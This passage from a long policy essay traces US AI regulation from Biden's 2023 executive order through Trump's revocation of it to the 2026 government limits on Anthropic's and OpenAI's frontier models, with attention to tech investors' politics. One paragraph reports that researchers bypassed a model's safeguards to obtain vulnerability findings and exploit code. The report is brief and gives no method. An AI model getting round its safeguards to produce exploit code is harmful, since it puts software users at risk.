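| The government should hire more technology talent | 91.5% |
| Non-compete agreements should be unenforceable nationwide | 83.5% |

The 97 percent of respondents who wanted better-informed officials were about 218 people, or roughly a quarter of all signatories. The other signatories might have answered differently. All the respondents had already publicly chosen Harris, so the survey can't show whether AI policy helped persuade them or how they differed from investors who backed Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz, who thought White House officials were ill-informed, could also have agreed with the statement about AI and crypto.

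The published results also include no figures on the order, the compute threshold or the voluntary commitments. An investor who wants officials to know more before they regulate AI may want strict rules that work, or may doubt that officials will ever know enough to write them. The order directed federal agencies to recruit AI specialists and make it easier for them to get visas. That fits what respondents said about hiring and immigration, but it doesn't prove that the signatories had the order in mind.

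The survey is better evidence about other issues. A quarter of respondents, or about 56 people, said that reproductive and women's rights were the most important issue for the next administration. The support for ending non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, suggests that most respondents liked at least one of Khan's policies, since her agency had issued a rule banning these agreements. Sixty-four percent said that Harris's policies largely matched their own views, but Snyder collected the answers before Harris released her economic proposals, so these respondents must have been judging her on Biden's record, her general outlook or the alternative.

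Respondents also explained in their own words why they had signed. Almost half mentioned agreement on policy, and a third of those who answered the question wanted to correct the impression that the industry had swung to Trump. Snyder concluded that opposition to Trump wasn't their only reason for signing.

### Khosla, Levie and Tusk

Vinod Khosla, who signed the pledge, had been OpenAI's first institutional investor, putting in $50 million in 2019. In November 2023 he grudgingly endorsed the order as "okay" and said that "people like Khan" had to go. He had warmed to the order by the time of *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI* (Rajvanshi, 2024), where he called it "reasonably balanced" and noted how many people had contributed to it, while warning that Europe had regulated itself out of the field. In *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024), he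 said that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most advanced models because of China, a position that went further than the order.

Khosla's later views suggest that AI policy didn't decide his vote. *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he "mostly" agreed with Trump's approach to AI but disagreed with most of Trump's other policies. In 2024 he had said that Trump had "depraved values." Khosla couldn't have known then what Trump's AI policy would become, but he had always wanted to beat China, and that goal hadn't drawn him to Trump.

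Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, said in July that Harris could quickly rally much of the industry if she produced a credible ten-point plan for business, technology and entrepreneurship within the week. The headline of Confino (2024), *Box CEO says to back Kamala Harris he'll need to see*, makes this a condition for Levie's own support, but in the quoted remarks he was predicting how others would react. He named two policies, not including the order: easier immigration for skilled workers and dropping the proposed tax on unrealized gains, which Andreessen had called the final straw.

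A month later Levie told Reuters that AI rules should for now focus more on applications than on the underlying models, which had yet to mature. Andreessen and Horowitz had made the same objection to the compute threshold. An investor or executive could therefore dislike the order's main mechanism and still hope Harris would win the industry over.

Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who had worked in politics, thought people were overcomplicating the matter. He told NPR that donors were backing Harris "because they don't want Donald Trump to be president." Tusk had given Biden a six-figure sum in 2020 but planned to give nothing in 2024, because he didn't think the money would help Biden win. Once Harris replaced Biden, he pledged six figures again. His explanation fits his own behavior well, since Harris had inherited Biden's AI policy but had a better chance of winning. It fits Hoffman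 less well, since he gave millions while Biden was still running, though Hoffman also talked far more about Trump than about any technology policy. It also doesn't explain everyone who signed the pledge, since many of Snyder's respondents cited Harris's policies.

Some investors also opposed Trump strongly enough to set aside their financial interests. David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners told Parvini and O'Brien that venture capitalists had "a lot of practical reasons" to support Trump, including policies that could raise profits and share prices. He backed Harris because he invested for the long term and thought inequality, war and global warming under Trump would make it harder to build healthy businesses.

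### Ben Horowitz's October letter

Horowitz tried to keep friendship and policy apart. On 4 October he emailed the staff of Andreessen Horowitz to say that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant" donation to groups supporting Harris's campaign. Axios' *Scoop* published the full text. He cited their friendship with Harris, whom they had known for more than ten years and who had helped with events at his house in the firm's early days. He didn't say how much they would give, and he didn't withdraw his July endorsement of Trump.

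The firm would still judge candidates only by its Little Tech agenda. Horowitz wrote that the Biden administration had been "exceptionally destructive" on technology, especially on crypto and AI. He was "very hopeful" that a Harris administration would be much better, but she and her team had "not yet stated what their tech policy will be."

Axios called the donation a "change of heart" and reported that Horowitz was encouraged by his conversations with Harris. Horowitz was more guarded in his letter. He said he had talked to Harris and her team several times about their likely policies and was encouraged by "my belief in her," which expresses trust in a friend rather than confidence in anything she had promised. Carson and McBride (2024) noted in *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* that he had stopped short of endorsing her policies.

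Horowitz also blamed the damage on "the Biden Administration" without mentioning that Harris was its vice president. This suggests that he didn't hold her responsible for the AI rules he hated, although he may just have been polite about a friend. If he had held her responsible, he would have had little reason to expect her to be much better, but eleven weeks after endorsing her opponent, he was still waiting for her to say what she would do.

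## Would Harris have kept the AI executive order, and what became of it?

Judging by her record and her party's platform, Harris would probably have kept Biden's AI executive order, but she doesn't seem to have promised this during the campaign. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Less than 18 months later, his administration was holding back new Anthropic and OpenAI models. Biden's order had not given officials the power to do that.

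### What analysts expected in 2024

Two days after Biden withdrew, Brookings' *How Harris and Trump differ on tech policy* (2024) predicted, mostly from her general belief in public oversight of AI, that Harris "likely would keep" his AI executive order, extend it and ask Congress for laws on privacy, cybersecurity and human safety. Brookings also expected her to continue Biden's antitrust enforcement and seek higher taxes on the very rich, which would have disappointed investors in both camps.

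The law firm Mintz had more information because it was writing after the Democratic convention in August. In *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration*, its lawyers and lobbyists thought Harris would "protect and build on" the order, though they warned that campaign statements often fail to predict how a president governs. They expected little from Congress. Most of the AI bills that had passed Senate committees authorized studies or coordination between agencies, so signing them would have given Harris only a small victory.

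Alondra Nelson told FedScoop that voters could "anticipate continuity" with Biden on science and technology, including the approach in the order and in Harris's London speech. Nelson had led work on Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier statement of principles.

The three forecasts that Harris would continue Biden's approach are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because they all relied largely on what she had said or done as his vice president, when she could hardly have opposed his order in public.

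Other observers expected her to go easier on the industry. David Harris of Berkeley cited its influence in her home state, and Horowitz trusted her as a friend. The day before the election, Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) predicted that companies would keep shaping policy if she won. Under Biden's order, developers reported to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said she was "not a regulator." The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft sat on a 22-member AI board at the Department of Homeland Security. Chatham House saw little chance of new legal powers because Congress would probably be deadlocked.

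Harris could have kept Biden's AI executive order and loosened its reporting requirements without amending it. A commerce secretary friendlier to the industry could have changed the compute threshold so that fewer companies had to report.

The courts might also have loosened the order. *One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (Wang, 2024) describes the main dispute as being over Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into "an expansive regulatory edict." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute testified that the act didn't let a president manage industries on an "ongoing" basis, and the order required ongoing reports from companies. Supporters replied that AI was a national security matter and that presidents of both parties had stretched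 the act before. Trump had used it in 2020 to keep meat plants supplying the country. Still, a court that agreed with Chilson could have struck down the reporting requirement even if Harris wanted to keep it.

### What Harris said during the campaign

In her convention speech, Harris promised to make sure that the United States led the world on AI and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century." Mintz quotes an unnamed key adviser to Harris who warned that AI could "clone voices, commit fraud, institutionalize bias, and undermine democracy." In September, Harris spoke of encouraging AI and digital assets, the industry's term for crypto, while protecting consumers. Her remarks could have appealed both to investors who wanted the order repealed and to officials who had helped write it.

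The Democratic platform was a little more specific. According to FedScoop, the draft mentioned the order, the government's drive to hire AI specialists and the AI Safety Institute. The final version praised the institute's joint approach with its British counterpart. It also called on the next administration to seek ways to work with China, "such as setting guardrails on the safe usage of artificial intelligence." The party probably wouldn't have promoted the order if it was about to abandon it. But the Democrats drafted the platform while Biden was still their candidate, so it is better evidence of his plans than of hers.

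Her campaign made two narrower promises, according to Nelson in GovCIO Media & Research's *How AI Policy Could Shake Out in a New Presidency*. Harris would make the National AI Research Resource permanent and fight the use of AI to fix housing prices. The resource, a pilot program started by the order, gives researchers access to computing power and models. Neither promise concerned the duties on developers.

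Harris did not commit to keeping, changing or dropping the order in any of these statements, so every forecast of what she would do with it was an inference. Mintz noted after the convention that she had announced priorities but no specific AI policies, and Horowitz was still complaining about this in October. Her silence made political sense, since her supporters included both Reid Hoffman, who approved of nearly all of the order, and Aaron Levie, who wanted rules aimed at applications instead of models.

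### Revocation, and what survived it

Trump had told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order "on day one," and he did, on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

The revocation came two days before the order's next deadline for federal agencies. By then, agencies had completed many of the tasks with fixed dates, including risk assessments and guidance for employers. Wang had pointed out in October that repeal would mainly affect the order's longer-term work, such as recruiting AI specialists and founding four research institutes. The reporting duty had no end date, so it would have continued under Harris.

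Thierer had told GovCIO Media & Research before the election that he had "a very hard time believing" Trump's team could eliminate the order completely. He expected them to narrow some parts and re-approve many others. They did eliminate the order, but he was partly right about the policy because the US AI Safety Institute survived. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

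The testing continued under the new name. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute early access to their models. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had been doing this work with the government for nearly two years, a period that spans both administrations. Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined them in May 2026. This part of Biden's policy lasted because it depended on the companies' consent, which Trump couldn't revoke.

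### Trump's own order on frontier models

The administration changed course because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had limited access to about 50 companies. When it proposed expanding access to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. As late as February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors.

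By May 2026 Trump was ready to sign an order that would let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. On 21 May, with executives already traveling to Washington for the ceremony, Trump called it off. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned him. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

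Sacks had left his White House job in March but still attended briefings on the draft, where he reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. According to Politico, as relayed by Kahn, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Andreessen and Horowitz had similar worries about where Biden's reporting requirement might lead. The new proposal was weaker than that requirement, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

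The victory lasted 12 days, until Trump privately signed an order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called it "a scaled-back version" of what Trump had refused to sign. The clearest reported difference is that the government's early access shrank from 90 days to 30.

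Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the defense of government computers. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to those models and for choosing, together with the developer, which trusted partners would get them next. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

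### The limits on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration used a separate measure, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that the ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

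Officials acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on older, weaker models and says that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new abilities. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it also says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

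The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, more than 100 according to Fortune. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

Anthropic objected mainly to how the government had acted. In a statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Reason suggested that the administration might be retaliating in its dispute with Anthropic over military use, though Anthropic did not allege this. The government had also paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model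 almost as capable as the original Mythos. But within two weeks it turned to OpenAI as well, which makes retaliation less convincing as the whole explanation.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the request was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited the launch at the government's request, but says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. OpenAI added that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from developers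 and cyber defenders, among others.

The administration cleared the model in early July, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive," according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Axios said the government and the companies were negotiating access case by case, in real time.

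### Biden's reporting duty beside Trump's order

| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary participation |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, until Commerce set other conditions | Cyber abilities above a threshold based on classified tests |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
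| What the developer provides | Training plans, security measures, test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Dangers considered | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

On paper, Trump's order is the lighter of the two because companies can decline to take part. It also addresses one of Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 complaints, since the NSA measures what a model can do instead of how much computation was used to train it.

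That change may not help startups. A company could tell from its computing bill whether it was near Biden's threshold, and few startups were. Trump's threshold is classified, so a company can't look it up, though it can ask the government whether its model qualifies. A small company that used little computing power to build a model that excels at hacking would not have had to report it under Biden's order, but the model could fall within Trump's definition.

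The table also leaves out the export controls, which were compulsory. Section 3(c) says only that the section itself doesn't authorize licensing. It doesn't stop officials from using other powers, as they did in June. The government limited the three models before the 60 days for designing the voluntary scheme had run out, so neither company went through the process that Trump's order describes.

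### Did Trump do what the founders had feared from Biden?

Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* made this charge in May, when the plan first leaked. Andreessen had suggested Biden's approach would lead to "tyranny" worse than anything the Communists and Fascists had imagined, and now Trump was considering formal reviews of new models, possibly by intelligence agencies. The article also quotes Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, as saying the direction of federal policy on frontier AI had become "worse than" it was under Biden.

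Techdirt exaggerated the contrast by calling Biden's program voluntary, because the reports were mandatory even though the testing agreements were voluntary. It was also writing before Trump signed anything, and the June order was milder than the review process Techdirt had predicted. Officials took Fable 5 away from its users ten days later, which supports the charge much better because no Biden official ever did that to an American model. When officials chose which companies could have GPT-5.6, they also came closer to the government control that Andreessen described to Joe Rogan than anything in Biden's order did.

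One reply is that the technology had changed. In July 2024 no finished model had reached Biden's compute threshold, while by 2026 the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. A person could consistently oppose controls on the models of 2024 and accept them on those of 2026. This is a good defense of having some controls, but a weaker defense of the action against Fable 5 if Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things. It also partly supports Biden's officials, who had said they were preparing for systems that didn't exist yet.

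The other reply, that the program is voluntary, is true of the June order but hard to apply to an export control, and Semafor calls even the order's reviews "nominally voluntary." A company that has just watched its competitor lose a product for 19 days will probably not feel free to refuse a White House request. Sacks had predicted this when he warned Trump about licensing in practice.

The founders' fear of a cartel is harder to judge. The limits applied to the leading companies, and for a few weeks they hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than any startup. Yet both companies then wanted permanent rules. Khan (2026) compares their June proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI asked for mandatory government evaluation before release, but not for a government power to block the model, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that failed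 its tests. Both proposals went further than Biden's order. Khan warns that audits and evaluations like those OpenAI proposed could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

Andreessen and Horowitz don't appear to have responded publicly to the June order or the limits on releases. According to Techdirt, shortly before the plan leaked, Andreessen was telling podcast audiences he was pleased that Biden's "ruinous" federal attacks on AI were over and unlikely to return.

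### Harris in Seoul, October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Harris said at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul that governments and companies had to act immediately against three existential dangers from AI: cyberattacks, AI-enabled weapons and systems that escape human control. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said, according to *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. She wanted the United States to work with China on international rules despite their rivalry.

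KFBK News Radio's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) adds that she proposed a federal oversight body and a treaty to regulate AI development. Reuters mentions neither proposal, and the radio station used AI to help produce its item, so both need better confirmation.

Harris's call for urgent safeguards is weak evidence that she would have regulated AI strictly as president from 2025. She made it after Mythos, after the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and after Trump had made government checks on new models respectable among Republicans. She was also campaigning for Democrats in the midterm elections and told the audience that she hadn't decided whether to run for president in 2028. Because she was out of office, she could call for safeguards without having to get them through Congress or defend them to donors.

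Her emphasis had also changed since her London speech, which focused on harms to individuals. All three dangers she named in Seoul were threats to security or human control. Her call to work with China is better evidence of what she might have done in 2025, because the Democratic platform she ran on had already proposed doing so.
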